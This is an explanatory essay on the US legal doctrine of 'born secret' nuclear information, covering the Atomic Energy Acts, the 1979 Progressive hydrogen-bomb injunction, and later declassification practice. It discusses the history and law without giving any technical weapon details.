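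In August 1946 the four senior reviewers, including Manley, told Groves that nobody could keep the facts of nature classified for long. They thought even trying for a year or two was bad for the country.

The system had cleared about 500 documents by the end of the year, or roughly 55 a month. According to OSTI, many scientists outside the project dismissed this as insignificant, but the reviewers had also spent much of their time studying complicated subjects and preparing the guides. Reviewing documents one at a time was inevitably slow. In January 1946 the committee had recommended releasing a few carefully chosen fields whole, but Manley recalled that a "panicky attitude" towards anything atomic made this very difficult. On 1 January 1947 the new Atomic Energy Commission took over the guides and the reviewers under the 1946 law on atomic secrecy.

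## What does it mean for information to be born secret?

In October 1945, Truman told Congress that restricting scientific communication might seem "drastic and far-reaching" but that the bomb was too dangerous for the usual concepts, as Wellerstein (2012) recounts in *A tale of openness and secrecy*. Congress then passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a new legal category of information that it had to keep secret, Restricted Data. This category covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissile material and the use of that material to produce power, except for data that the Commission decided was safe to publish.

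This definition doesn't mention who created the data, who owns it or whether any official has seen it. (The same omission now matters for text that an AI model generates.) Information on the listed subjects is therefore secret as soon as it exists and stays secret until the government releases it. Lawyers and historians call such information "born secret" or "born classified". The Act contains neither phrase and never states that Restricted Data is classified, but Quist points out in *Declassifying Classified Information* (1993) that the Act's controls have that effect. He knew of no US statutes other than this Act and its successor that classify information.

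The idea came from the Manhattan Project, where, as Quist writes, all information on atomic energy was secret by default. The Army had imposed that rule on people who worked for it, but Congress put it into a law that applied to everyone.

In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, which is still in force, Congress kept the phrase "all data" and added "design" to the part on weapons. It defined design to include the research behind a plan as well as the drawings, so a calculation can count as design. It also replaced "power" with the broader word "energy". Congress made a larger change to the rules for releasing information.

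### One fact under two systems

Most American government secrets become classified only when an official with the proper authority decides that they need protection, so they are not born secret. Presidents set the rules for these secrets by executive order. The information must also belong to the government or be under its control.

Suppose a physicist who has never had a security clearance or a government contract correctly works out from published papers how one part of a hydrogen bomb functions. Under the ordinary classification system, her result would not be classified, even if the Pentagon has the same fact in a secret file, because she didn't get it from the file. No official could classify her notebook, and she could tell a colleague or send the result to a journal without breaking any classification rule.

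Under the 1954 Act, her result is Restricted Data when she writes it down, even if nobody in the government knows she exists. If the government already has the fact, the fact is already secret. If the fact is new, the Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's secrecy powers, presumes it is classified until an official decides. This presumption is in the department's rules, *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018). She can't easily find out which case applies, because an official who told her would be confirming that she was right.

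Neither the researcher nor her colleague has permission to hold Restricted Data, but she commits the main disclosure offence by telling the colleague her result only if she intends to harm the United States or help a foreign country, or has reason to believe that somebody will use the data that way. If she trusts the colleague, she probably has no such reason, so she could discuss the result without committing that crime even though it is legally secret.

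Publishing is riskier because foreign governments read journals. A prosecutor could argue that anyone who publishes part of a bomb design has reason to believe that doing so will help a foreign country. The defendant could reply that she used only published papers, so any competent foreign physicist could do the same. The Act does not settle who is right.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 also required anyone who made an invention or discovery useful in an atomic weapon to report it to the Atomic Energy Commission within 90 days, unless a patent application already described it.

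### Penalties and injunctions

| Offence | 1946 Act | 1954 Act | Law today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosing Restricted Data with intent to injure the US or give a foreign nation an advantage | Death or life in prison, if the jury recommended it and the person intended to injure the US; otherwise up to 20 years, a $20,000 fine or both | Death or life in prison, if the jury recommended it; otherwise the same | Life in prison, or any term of years, a fine of up to $100,000 or both |
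| Disclosing it with reason to believe that someone will use it in either way | Up to 10 years, a $10,000 fine or both | The same | Up to 10 years, a $50,000 fine or both |
| Knowingly disclosing it to an unauthorized person, as a present or former official, soldier, contractor or licensee | No separate offence | A fine of up to $2,500 | A fine of up to $12,500 |

Congress removed the death penalty in 1969, according to the notes in the US Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*. The offence in the last row requires no harmful purpose, but it is aimed at people with government ties and carries no prison term. However, the US Code's loose wording also applies it to "whoever conspires to communicate or to receive" the data, which might include outsiders. Prosecutors need the express direction of the Attorney General to bring charges for the main disclosure offences.

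The government can also try to stop a disclosure before it happens. Under the 1946 Act, the Commission could ask a court for an injunction if it judged that somebody had violated the Act or was about to. Since 1954 the Attorney General has made the request, and under the US Code the court may grant it after "a showing" that the Commission's judgement is correct. An injunction against an author would be a prior restraint, an order forbidding publication in advance.

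The injunction power depends on the same intent rules. A court can forbid only a violation of the Act, and an outsider who discloses Restricted Data without a harmful purpose or reason to expect harm does not obviously violate it. So the government would have to show what the physicist had reason to believe, as well as what her paper contained. It has tried this in court only once, in 1979, against the magazine *The Progressive*.

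### Three standards for release

| Category | Information can come out if publishing it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data under the 1946 Act | Would not adversely affect the common defence and security | The five members of the AEC |
| Restricted Data under the 1954 Act | Would pose no "undue risk" | The AEC; now the Department of Energy |
| Formerly Restricted Data | Would pose no "unreasonable risk" | The AEC, now the Department of Energy, jointly with the Department of Defense; the President if they disagree |

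Read literally, the 1946 test allowed almost no information to be released. A measurement might help American power companies a great deal and a hostile country only slightly, but even that slight help would count as an adverse effect. Quist reports that the AEC's second Director of Classification found it hard to conclude that any release would have no adverse effect. In practice the Commission was more flexible, and by 1950 it was weighing the value of information to an enemy against its value to the United States.

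The word "undue" gave that weighing a legal basis. Quist writes that Congress made the change because it wanted private industry to develop nuclear power and wanted to share civilian technology with other countries.

Formerly Restricted Data is still secret, despite its name. The armed forces needed information about using nuclear weapons, such as their locations and capabilities, but the clearances for Restricted Data were cumbersome for ordinary military work. In 1948 the AEC set up a forerunner, called Type B, for people with only military clearances. Under the 1954 Act, the AEC and the Department of Defense could jointly move information out of Restricted Data if it mainly concerned military use and they could protect it as ordinary defence secrets. The United States still cannot give this information to another country without a special agreement. Since 2013 the Departments of Energy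 and Defense have also been able to move weapon-design information back into Restricted Data, under the US Code's section on *Classification and Declassification of Restricted Data*.

Congress defined neither "undue" nor "unreasonable". Quist presumes that an undue risk is smaller than an unreasonable one, because Restricted Data has tighter protection. If so, Formerly Restricted Data should be easier to release. But two departments have to agree to release it, and either can delay the decision, so the looser test may not make much practical difference.

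### Did Congress mean to cover private work?

During the war, officials had assumed that nuclear secrecy applied only to material from government employees. Wellerstein finds the 1946 Act "much more vague" on this point. It was fairly common at the time to read the Act as covering a private citizen's weapon design. James Newman, a lawyer who had worked on the bill for the Senate, argued in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1947 that it applied to data from a scientist's own research as well as data from a government laboratory.

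Several parts of the text support Newman. The disclosure offences apply to "whoever" has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully". The duty to report inventions applied to "any person", which suggests that Congress expected people outside the government to make discoveries too. When Congress added a lesser offence for officials and contractors in 1954, it named them, so it evidently could have limited the other offences to insiders in the same way.

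The case for a narrower reading rests more on the Act's purpose than on its wording. Congress told the Commission to encourage the "free interchange of ideas and criticisms" that science needs. The severe penalties depend on harmful intent or an expectation of harm, which suggests Congress was thinking mainly of spies. In 1954 Congress added that the Commission could restrict information only where the Act or another law gave it the power. That clause doesn't help much, because the dispute is over how much power the Act gave. The First Amendment's guarantee of free speech is a stronger reason to doubt that the government can enforce the broad reading, but it limits what Congress may do and is poor evidence of what Congress meant. On the Act's wording alone, Newman seems to have been right.

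### The Philadelphia Story

Nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania were the first to test the question, when they turned their seminars on the Smyth Report into a book. The group, five faculty members and four graduate students, was led by William Stephens. They had worked on radar during the war and had signed no secrecy agreement about the bomb. They wanted to show that secrecy was futile, and their department head wrote in the introduction that any physicist, from any country, could have learned as much from Smyth and the published literature.

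Early in 1946 their publisher, McGraw-Hill, showed the manuscript to two reviewers, who thought the War Department would consider parts of it classified. The physicists held a press conference to denounce censorship. Wellerstein writes that they then sent the book to the War Department and asked it to confirm that no legal restriction applied. The new declassification office had never reviewed work from outside the project.

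Chapter 11 discussed how to assemble a bomb and included implosion, which was still so secret that officials avoided the word. Manley and Norris Bradbury, the new director of Los Alamos, immediately saw that they could ask the authors to leave out assembly methods altogether, but that objecting to particular sentences would reveal which ones were right. Bradbury urged the War Department to say only that the book did not involve the project's work.

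Groves wanted the section removed. His declassification officer, William Hutchinson, went to Philadelphia in July and accused the physicists of having seen secret reports, because they knew the rate of plutonium production and the word "implosion." Stephens answered that Bohr had given the rate in the *New York Times* and that the word was in the dictionary. The physicists agreed to cut the section if Groves would write that they were under no suspicion. They cut it, but Groves declined to write the letter, saying he had not accused anyone.

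So far the government had relied on persuasion. Truman had signed the Atomic Energy Act by October 1946, but it took effect only in January 1947, when the AEC took over the case along with its new legal powers. William Parsons, a naval officer who had armed the Hiroshima bomb in flight, had heard about the book over drinks with some of the university's younger physicists. He suspected they were trying out guesses on former Los Alamos scientists and learning from their reactions, and called this "a most effective and unfair form of spying". He didn't know that they had already agreed to drop the section. He also feared that the commissioners might be liable under the Act if the book came out.

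If the deleted section was Restricted Data, it was illegal to pass around the 30 or 40 copies of the draft already in circulation. The publisher had lost the list of who had them, so an FBI agent asked Stephens to write out the names from memory. Stephens first wanted to know what would happen to those people and what exactly the Commission objected to. In February 1948 the Commission refused to approve the text, saying it did not match what the authors had agreed with the Army. The book appeared late that year without the section, and almost nobody noticed it. One of the former graduate students then had to answer for his part in the book at a security hearing.

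The AEC never took the authors to court, so nobody learned whether it could have stopped them. They had given up the implosion section before the Act took effect, and Stephens thought they could have avoided the affair by not asking for an opinion.

### *Scientific American*, 1950

In March 1950, after *Scientific American* had started printing its April issue, the AEC asked the magazine to cut several passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, wrote the article. The magazine complied and destroyed about 3,000 printed copies while an AEC officer watched. Its publisher, Gerard Piel, protested that the physics was already public. The magazine had printed an article on the subject by Louis Ridenour the month before.

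Bethe's case was a poor test of whether the law applied to private authors, because he still advised the AEC and had a clearance. His position also gave the AEC a better reason to object. Readers could take a statement from Ridenour as an informed guess, but if Bethe repeated it, a foreign government might conclude that the guess was right. But destroying the magazines drew far more attention to the deleted passages than an ordinary article would have received.

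In both cases the authors or publishers gave way, and Wellerstein writes that few others challenged the rules over the next two decades. Officials mostly followed Bradbury's advice and declined to comment on what outsiders wrote.

### Private technology and the present rules

The government has also restricted technology that companies developed with their own money. Around 1970 the AEC made KMS Industries, a Michigan company, stop its laser fusion research, then let it resume under security controls. Silex Systems, an Australian company, invented a way to enrich uranium with lasers, and in 2001 the Department of Energy classified parts of the method. Such secrecy can prevent a company from explaining its product to investors or customers.

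An internal study in 1990 recommended dropping privately generated information from Restricted Data. The Department of Energy did not do this, but it limited who could classify such information. By 2013 the *Code of Federal Regulations* required the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy to make the decision personally and in writing. The rule was still in force on 6 August 2026. The Department must also announce the decision publicly, though it need not reveal any details.

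Under the same rules, officials may classify new information only if they can reasonably expect its release to cause undue risk, and they may not classify it if they have significant doubt about the need. They must consider whether experts already know the information. Basic science is generally unclassified, while detailed weapon designs are generally secret. The Act, by contrast, makes everything on the listed subjects secret until somebody finds it safe to release.

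It isn't clear how the Act and the Department's rules fit together for the physicist in the example. Under the Act her result is already secret, but the rules are written as if private information becomes classified when the Secretary signs. If she published before that, she could argue that the Department itself had not treated her work as secret. This might persuade a court about what she had reason to believe, but a regulation cannot change the statute's definition.

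The regulation may not last, either. In May 2026 the Department of Energy issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), which sets expiry dates for many of its rules, including the nuclear classification rules. The Department can extend them for up to five years at a time. The change was due to take effect on 13 July 2026 unless significant objections led the Department to withdraw it. If the classification rules expired, "all data" would remain in the Act, but outsiders would lose the requirement that the Secretary or Deputy Secretary decide personally.

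## What did the Progressive hydrogen bomb case decide?

In 1979 the US government asked a court to forbid outsiders to publish their own account of a nuclear weapon, a step officials had avoided with the Pennsylvania physicists. The account was for *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly in Madison, Wisconsin, with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editor, Erwin Knoll, and managing editor, Samuel Day, had asked a freelance writer named Howard Morland for an article on nuclear secrecy. Morland had served in the air force and taken a few science courses at university. He chose to explain the hydrogen bomb, which gets energy from fusing light nuclei as well as from fission and can be far more powerful than a fission bomb.

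### From encyclopedias to an injunction

Morland (1999) recalls in *The Holocaust Bomb* that he first wanted a picture for a slide show, showing each major part of the weapon with the logo of the company that made it. He started before he learned that the information was secret. He compared encyclopedia articles, including ones by Edward Teller and Hans Bethe, who had both worked on the weapon, and found that the explanations did not all agree.

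*Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981), written by four physicists who gave evidence against the injunction, describes the rest of Morland's research. For six months he read, toured weapons plants on visits that the Department of Energy had arranged, and asked people in the field whether his diagrams were right. He called this "a process of elimination". Parsons had suspected the Pennsylvania physicists of using the same method.

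In February 1979 Day sent a draft to several reviewers. One of them, a graduate student, gave his copy to George Rathjens, a political scientist at MIT, who urged the magazine not to print the article and then handed the draft to the Department of Energy. The editors also sent the Department a copy, with a letter asking it to verify the article's technical accuracy. Robert Warren, the federal judge who heard the case, found in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) that the editors' copy arrived on 27 February.

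Officials replied that parts of the article were Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite them. They wanted to remove about a fifth of the text, which was 3,350 words long by the count in Time's *A judge uses "prior restraint"*. The editors refused, and on 7 March their lawyer said they would publish unless the government promptly got a restraining order.

The government sued the next day. On 9 March Warren issued a temporary restraining order, remarking that he would want to "think a long hard time before I gave the hydrogen bomb to Idi Amin", then the dictator of Uganda. Morland says Warren had not yet read the article. On 26 March, after both sides had filed affidavits, Warren offered to appoint five mediators. The two sides did not both agree, and he issued a preliminary injunction, to last until the court's final decision.

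### Can public facts add up to a secret?

The government relied on the born-secret reading of the Atomic Energy Act. Goodale (1979), a media lawyer, noted in *'Born Classified'* that this spared the government from having to show that anyone had classified or leaked the information.

Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. Government lawyers answered that some of the information in his article had never been published. They also claimed that public information could become secret once a writer had "synthesized and collated" it into something that would do immediate, direct and irreparable harm.

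This claim has some merit. Suppose, for illustration, that a bomb-maker has to settle three questions and that books and magazines offer four answers to each. Every answer is public, but there are 64 combinations, and a reliable article that gives the right one saves its readers from trying the other 63. Warren reasoned similarly. He thought the article could help a medium-sized country bypass blind alleys, and he cited the French physicists of the late 1930s, who overlooked part of how a chain reaction multiplies, a mistake that no other nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

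The defence quoted Learned Hand, a federal judge who had written in an espionage case that condensing and rearranging public information does not give a foreign government an advantage in the legal sense. That rule is sensible when the information is easy to condense and rearrange, but the two sides disagreed about how easy it was here.

Bethe, who supported the injunction, argued by letter with Ray Kidder, a weapons physicist at the Livermore laboratory who opposed it. Morland (2002) published their letters as *The 1979 Bethe–Kidder Correspondence*. Kidder sent Bethe several published articles. Bethe replied that a foreigner who put two of them together might get the idea but would have to be "very astute", and that the most creative scientists do not usually read very much. Kidder thought a serious bomb team would certainly find the articles in a systematic search and understand them when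 read side by side.

Kidder is more convincing about a government that has already decided to build a hydrogen bomb, since a literature search costs almost nothing compared with the factories. Bethe was also thinking of governments that had not decided. He worried most about South Africa and Argentina, and thought they might be tempted to start on a fission bomb if the hydrogen bomb looked easy to build.

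### What the witnesses swore

| Witness | Position | Testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Cyrus Vance (for the government) | Secretary of State | Publication would help hydrogen bombs spread and irreparably harm national security |
| Hans Bethe (for the government) | Physicist, Cornell University | The public literature did not contain the article's design ideas, which would substantially speed up other countries' work |
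| Jack Rosengren (for the government) | Weapons physicist and consultant | No public source correctly described the type of weapon the United States used |
| Theodore Postol (for the magazine) | Physicist, Argonne National Laboratory | A competent physicist could reach the same conclusions within hours from an encyclopedia diagram |
| Ray Kidder (for the magazine) | Weapons physicist, Livermore | Rosengren's affidavit was misleading and partly wrong |
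| Kosta Tsipis (friend of the court) | Physicist, MIT | The article was not nearly enough to build a weapon but could save another country time |

Vance admitted that he lacked the training to judge the article and was relying on other officials, according to the excerpts in *The United States vs. The Progressive*. Bethe, whose own article the AEC had cut in 1950, particularly impressed Warren. Seven more physicists backed Postol in nearly identical statements.

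Neither the weapons designers nor the physicists without access to weapons secrets were well placed to judge how hard the secret was to find. The designers already knew the answer, so it might have looked easier or harder to reach than it was. The other physicists could judge what the literature suggested, but not whether their conclusions were right. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked Judge Warren to appoint independent experts. He declined, saying they would only add to the opinions on both sides.

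The government also made an accusation that the defence could not openly discuss. In a secret affidavit, Rosengren and another consultant said that Morland must have had a great deal of help from somebody with access to design secrets. DeVolpi and colleagues think this strongly influenced the court. They later examined the government's analysis and found nothing in it to justify the accusation.

### How Warren reached his decision

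The main obstacle for the government was the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, in which the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren saw three differences. That history covered events from three to twenty years earlier, while Morland's subject was a current weapon. In 1971 the government had given no convincing reason to think publication would cause anything worse than embarrassment. In 1979 the government could point to a specific statute, the Atomic Energy Act. Warren compared the article to a wartime report of troop movements, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government could stop.

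Warren added that he would have issued the injunction even without the Act, because the government had met the constitutional test. The *New York Times* and other newspapers told the appeals court that he had misquoted that test. Justice Potter Stewart's 1971 version required that publication would "surely" cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage, but Warren wrote of the "likelihood" of such damage. The objection is serious because Warren said elsewhere only that the article "could possibly" help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster.

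The government also had to satisfy the Act's intent rule. Knoll and Day swore that they had no reason to believe anyone would use the article to injure the United States or help a foreign nation, and their lawyers argued that the Act required bad faith. The government replied that officials had given the editors such a reason by warning them. Warren found the requirement met. He quoted Knoll's belief that publication would benefit the country, but evidently didn't think a sincere belief was a defence. If an official warning is enough, the government can establish this part of the offence by warning an author, and an author who asks it to check his work invites such a warning.

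Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make. Wrongly stopping the article would seriously infringe press freedom, but that could be corrected later, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He called this difference the "disparity of risk".

Warren's comparison leaves out probability. An injunction was certain to restrict the magazine, while the article could contribute to a nuclear war only through a long chain of events. Warren wrote that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide and that a country would need a large, sophisticated industry to build the bomb. The relevant quantity is the damage of such a war multiplied by how much the article raised its chances. A judge who considers only the damage will side with the government in almost any case about nuclear weapons. Warren had made a better argument on 9 March, when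 he said that a mere delay would do the magazine no substantial harm, but that argument weakened as the months passed.

### The report on the library shelf

In May 1979 Dimitri Rotow, a researcher for the ACLU, found a 1956 report on weapons tests on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The library had also made a similar report from 1958 available, and the government conceded that the 1958 report revealed all three ideas it had called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb.

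GAO, which audits the government for Congress, explains in *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) that the Department of Energy had declassified such reports by mistake during a hurried review of nearly 1.5 million documents. One very sensitive document had been available since July 1975, and nobody had recorded who read or copied it. In GAO's *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979), an expert who took part in the review calls the release of one document the most serious breach of security since the Second World War.

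The magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, but he refused on 15 June in a second opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). He held that an accidental release did not put the reports in the public domain, and said he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had obtained the vital data. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*, the defendants could not read this opinion at the time.

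A document should reasonably keep its legal protection despite one reviewer's error, especially if officials withdraw it as soon as they discover the mistake. But even if the government may reclassify a report, silencing a magazine may no longer prevent any harm. Warren admitted that he did not know whether the secret was already lost. Since the law presumes that a prior restraint is unconstitutional, that doubt should probably have counted against the government.

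### How the lawsuit confirmed the article

By suing, the government also revealed that Morland was broadly right. It admitted in a memorandum filed in secret that the litigation confirmed his information as "essentially correct", and several officials and weapons scientists said much the same in public affidavits. In the illustration with 64 combinations, Rosengren could testify that Morland had proposed the right one, which Morland could not confirm himself.

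DeVolpi and colleagues think the article had essentially no value to another country without such confirmation. They complained in a letter to Senator John Glenn that the government had breached its own security. The Department of Energy classified the letter, but several newspapers printed it, including the *Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley.

Officials made a smaller mistake of the same kind when they censored one of Postol's affidavits. They removed the page numbers from its list of references but left them in the same list attached to another affidavit, so anyone who compared the two could see which pages mattered. The omission of a sentence about Hanford from the Smyth Report had given readers a similar clue.

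Wilson (2021), a historian of science, asks in *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* whether the government leaked the secret by trying to suppress it. It largely did. If the Department had declined to comment, as Bradbury had advised in 1946, Morland's article would have remained one unconfirmed account among several. Declining to comment would also have been risky, because a foreign weapons team might have recognized a good idea on its own.

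### The letter that ended the case

The magazine's lawyers appealed and asked for an early hearing. An appeals judge turned down part of this request in June, and the Supreme Court did not speed up the case either (U.S. Supreme Court, 1979). The appeals court heard arguments in Chicago in mid-September. By then government lawyers had added the claim that the First Amendment does not protect technical information at all.

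A letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California, gave the government a reason to drop the case. As a hobby, Hansen had run a contest to see who could first produce a hydrogen bomb design that the Department of Energy would classify. He pieced together his own account without having seen Morland's and sent it to Senator Charles Percy. The Department classified the letter and obtained a restraining order against the *Daily Californian*, but another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed the letter on 16 September.

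The government dropped the case the next day, saying that Hansen's letter had made the secret public. Hansen's success supports Morland's claim that an amateur could work out the main ideas, though six months of publicity and court filings may have helped him. Knoll told *The Harvard Crimson* that the case had so far cost the magazine $150,000 in legal fees. *The Progressive* published the article unaltered in its November issue.

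### Was it the first such restraint?

Warren believed his injunction would be the first prior restraint "in this fashion" in the country's history. The newspaper report *Judge, in landmark decision, bars article on H-bomb* went further and called it the first time a US court had in effect censored the press.

The newspaper was wrong. The Justice Department obtained an order against the *New York Times* on 15 June 1971, according to Today in Civil Liberties History's *The Secret That Exploded*. The order stopped the *Times* from printing more of the Pentagon Papers until the Supreme Court ruled on 30 June. In 1972 the government also won a permanent injunction over a book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA employee, and an appeals court upheld it.

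The 1979 case was still unusual. The temporary orders of 1971 lasted about two weeks, while *The Progressive* was under restraint for more than six months. Secrecy & Government Bulletin's *Twenty Years After* (1999) calls the preliminary injunction unprecedented. It was also the first injunction the government had won against a publisher under the Atomic Energy Act, and it covered information the author had worked out for himself.

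### Did the public need the technical content?

Knoll argued that secrecy deprived people of information they needed to judge arms control, safety, environmental damage and military spending. Warren saw "no plausible reason" why an informed debate required technical details of the bomb. Jeremy Stone, director of the Federation of American Scientists, agreed with Warren, and the Federation tried to arrange a compromise. The defence replied that the First Amendment does not allow a judge to decide what the press needs to print.

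That is a strong legal answer, but it doesn't show that the public needed the details. A citizen can judge the cost of warheads or the pollution from a factory without knowing how a hydrogen bomb works. Even DeVolpi and colleagues, who had reviewed the draft for Day, thought at the time that Morland could make his points in far less specific terms.

They make a better case about nuclear testing. Some weapons officials claimed that the United States might have to keep testing to be sure its existing weapons still worked, and independent scientists can't check such a claim without understanding the basic principles of the weapons. But several former weapons scientists were already disputing the claim in public, so this argument supports giving independent experts access to information more than it supports explaining the bomb in a magazine.

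Morland included the details for a different reason. He wanted to show that "the ultimate secret" was not really secret, which required an accurate description. This argument made sense before the lawsuit, but once the government had confirmed his description, he had shown that an outsider could find the secret, even if nobody ever printed it.

### Did any country gain from it?

In an essay last revised in 2007, Morland pointed out that the world still had the same five acknowledged hydrogen-bomb powers as in 1979, and concluded that the government's witnesses had been wrong. His count leaves out India, which said it had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1998, though some experts doubt that the test fully worked. North Korea said it tested one in 2017. No account of the case traces either programme to Morland's article. South Africa and Argentina, the countries that worried Bethe most, never built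 a hydrogen bomb.

This record does not prove that the article was harmless. Few governments have wanted a hydrogen bomb and had the means to build one, and a country that had saved a year by reading *The Progressive* would have had no reason to say so. The article could have saved time, since according to one government affidavit the existing powers had taken between two and nine years to get from a fission bomb to a hydrogen bomb. Bethe cited France, which he thought had taken ten years, although its first fission and hydrogen bomb tests, in 1960 and 1968, were eight years apart. But the article itself probably added little, because by November 1979 Hansen's letter was in print and the Los Alamos reports had been on open shelves for years.

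The physicist Freeman Dyson first told Morland that millions of people would suffer because of what he had done. In 1984 Dyson wrote that publication had instead taken the glory out of weapons design and so would keep first-rate scientists from driving the arms race, but there is no good evidence for either prediction.

### What the courts left undecided

After the government dropped its case, the appeals court vacated the injunction without ruling on Judge Warren's reasoning. Warren had not given a final judgment either. He had issued a preliminary injunction, which requires only a reasonable likelihood that the government will win. He held that the Atomic Energy Act applied to a magazine and was not unconstitutionally vague. He also thought the government had met the Pentagon Papers test, so he did not have to decide whether Congress could authorize an injunction on weaker evidence of harm.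 If Congress cannot, calling information born secret would add little to the government's ability to stop an outsider from publishing it.

The courts also did not decide whether the government could punish an outsider after publication. The defence had not disputed the government's right to bring criminal charges. The Justice Department opened an inquiry, then announced in September 1980 that it would not prosecute anyone.

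Writers disagree about whether the case set a precedent. Richard Parker writes in the First Amendment Encyclopedia that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for later decisions. DeVolpi and colleagues concluded that the case set no legal precedent and that the government kept its born-secret interpretation intact by withdrawing. Their view is closer to the legal position, because a trial judge's opinion does not bind other courts, even when no court has vacated the accompanying order. Another judge could find Warren's reasoning persuasive or reject all of it.

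## How has nuclear information been declassified since 1947?

A newspaper printed Hansen's letter in 1979, but published nuclear information remains legally secret until officials declassify it. *Declassifying Classified Information* notes that, until then, the Department of Energy forbids employees who know the subject to comment on what has been published.

### How officials decide

The AEC kept the guides and reviewers it took over from the Army. Only government employees may decide what information can be public, though some contractors' employees may apply those decisions to documents. Quist reports that in 1947, the AEC's first year, about 120 scientists and engineers reviewed some 1,200 documents and recommended releasing more than 1,000. They refused so few that laboratories were probably submitting mainly papers they expected to pass. Britain and Canada adopted the American guide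 too. Without a shared guide, any of the three countries could have released what the others were protecting.

In 1948, to speed up releases, the AEC listed fields of research that were unlikely to yield secrets. A laboratory with permission to work openly in one of these fields could publish a report once its director had found no Restricted Data in it. In 1949 more than half of the technical papers from AEC laboratories came out this way, without formal review.

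In 1950 the AEC set out three rules. Weapons information would stay secret, basic science would be free unless it related directly to weapons, and the United States would not exchange information on industrial uses with other countries until international control existed. For everything else, reviewers asked whether release would help the American programme more than that of "a potential enemy". The AEC could therefore publish, for example, the design of a radiation detector that twenty American laboratories would use, even if a Soviet laboratory copied it.

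The question is most useful when there is a single enemy that already has a nuclear programme. A country starting from nothing might gain far more from the same paper, and by 1990 the Department of Energy's criteria began with how much a release would help countries without nuclear weapons. Priorities also varied by field. In 1974 the AEC had five standards for five areas of information, one of which put slowing down hostile nations ahead of American progress, while another did the reverse.

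### Reactors for industry and diplomacy

President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme offered other countries civilian nuclear technology, although Congress had largely ruled out such sharing in 1946. The looser release test in the 1954 Act helped both this programme and American companies that wanted to build power reactors. The AEC also created a simpler clearance, called L, which let company employees read Restricted Data at the Confidential level, just below Secret. The AEC could therefore give a report to industry by downgrading it to Confidential, without making it public.

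In April 1955 the AEC began to release most of its information on civilian reactors. Over the next ten months, 35 scientists and engineers at Oak Ridge reviewed 30,773 Secret reports that might be useful to business. They declassified 10,916 and downgraded 8,574 to Confidential, which gave companies access to 63% of the reports and the public access to 35%. The AEC also used newly released information in its papers for the August 1955 United Nations conference on peaceful uses of atomic energy in Geneva. Reviewers checked about 11,000 documents for that conference.

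The AEC issued a new guide in December 1956, mainly "to enable industry to design, construct and operate civilian power reactors". The guide and a 1957 supplement also declassified most of the chemistry of processing used reactor fuel, which countries use to recover plutonium. By January 1960 nearly everything about isolating and handling plutonium was unclassified. Groves had kept plutonium metallurgy out of the Smyth Report, but fifteen years later the AEC released it for a power industry that might use plutonium as fuel. Quist points out that the same information is useful for separating plutonium for weapons, and he counts fuel processing among the most significant releases for countries seeking a bomb.

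Diplomacy probably mattered more for fusion, since nobody was close to selling a fusion reactor. The United States and Britain approved a joint declassification guide in January 1958. On 30 August, two days before a second United Nations conference opened in Geneva, they announced there that they were declassifying all research on controlled fusion. Quist dates the announcement and the conference to 1957, but the AEC report he cites covers the second half of 1958.

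In the mid-1990s the Department of Energy estimated how much it and the AEC had released in each field.

| Field | Estimated share declassified | By |
|---|---|---|
| Basic science | 100% | 1953 |
| Civilian nuclear power | 100% | 1959 |
| Separating uranium isotopes | About 50% | 1989 |
| Nuclear weapon technology | About 50% | 1993 |

These percentages are a poor measure of danger, because the declassified half of weapons information could be the less useful half. Officials chose the order of release, although it fits the idea that facts of nature are the hardest to keep secret. They released reactor engineering within a few years largely because companies and foreign governments wanted it. Enrichment also had commercial uses, but it was a direct route to bomb material.

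### A document a minute

In 1971, after the Pentagon Papers controversy, the AEC started searching its files for documents that no longer needed to be secret. By the end of 1978, reviewers had examined about 2.8 million documents and declassified 52% of them. The AEC normally required two reviews before a release, but it accepted one for this effort, and some reviewers judged documents outside their specialities. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people went through 388,092 documents in 33 days, which is about 470 per person per day, or one a minute for eight hours.

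The mistakes in this hurried review came to light during the *Progressive* case. The Department later estimated that 1% to 3% of the released documents, or roughly 15,000 to 44,000, should not have been released. The figure for Los Alamos was higher, at 6%, but it came from boxes that had already alarmed a historian, so it may not represent the rest.

In 1979 the Department ordered its staff to protect all the released documents as if they were still classified until someone could review them again. This could keep new readers from seeing the documents, but it could not retrieve copies or undo what people had already learned from them. A mistaken decision to keep a document secret is easier to correct, since officials can release it later.

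This asymmetry gives reviewers a reason to wait. As an illustration, suppose a report would bring 1 unit of benefit for each of the next ten years that it is public, but has a 5% chance of containing something that would do 100 units of harm. Releasing it now has an expected value of 10 minus 5, or 5 units. If a year's study would settle whether the report is dangerous, waiting has an expected value of 8.55 units, because there is a 95% chance that the public gets the remaining nine years of benefit.

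If nobody studies the report during that year, waiting is worth only 9 minus 5, or 4 units, and a cautious reviewer can make the same case for delay the next year. The possibility of a permanent mistake therefore justifies delay only when somebody uses the time to learn more. Reviewers may prefer to wait anyway, because the 1970s releases led to a Senate inquiry, while keeping a report secret needlessly seldom gets anyone into trouble.

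### The Openness Initiative

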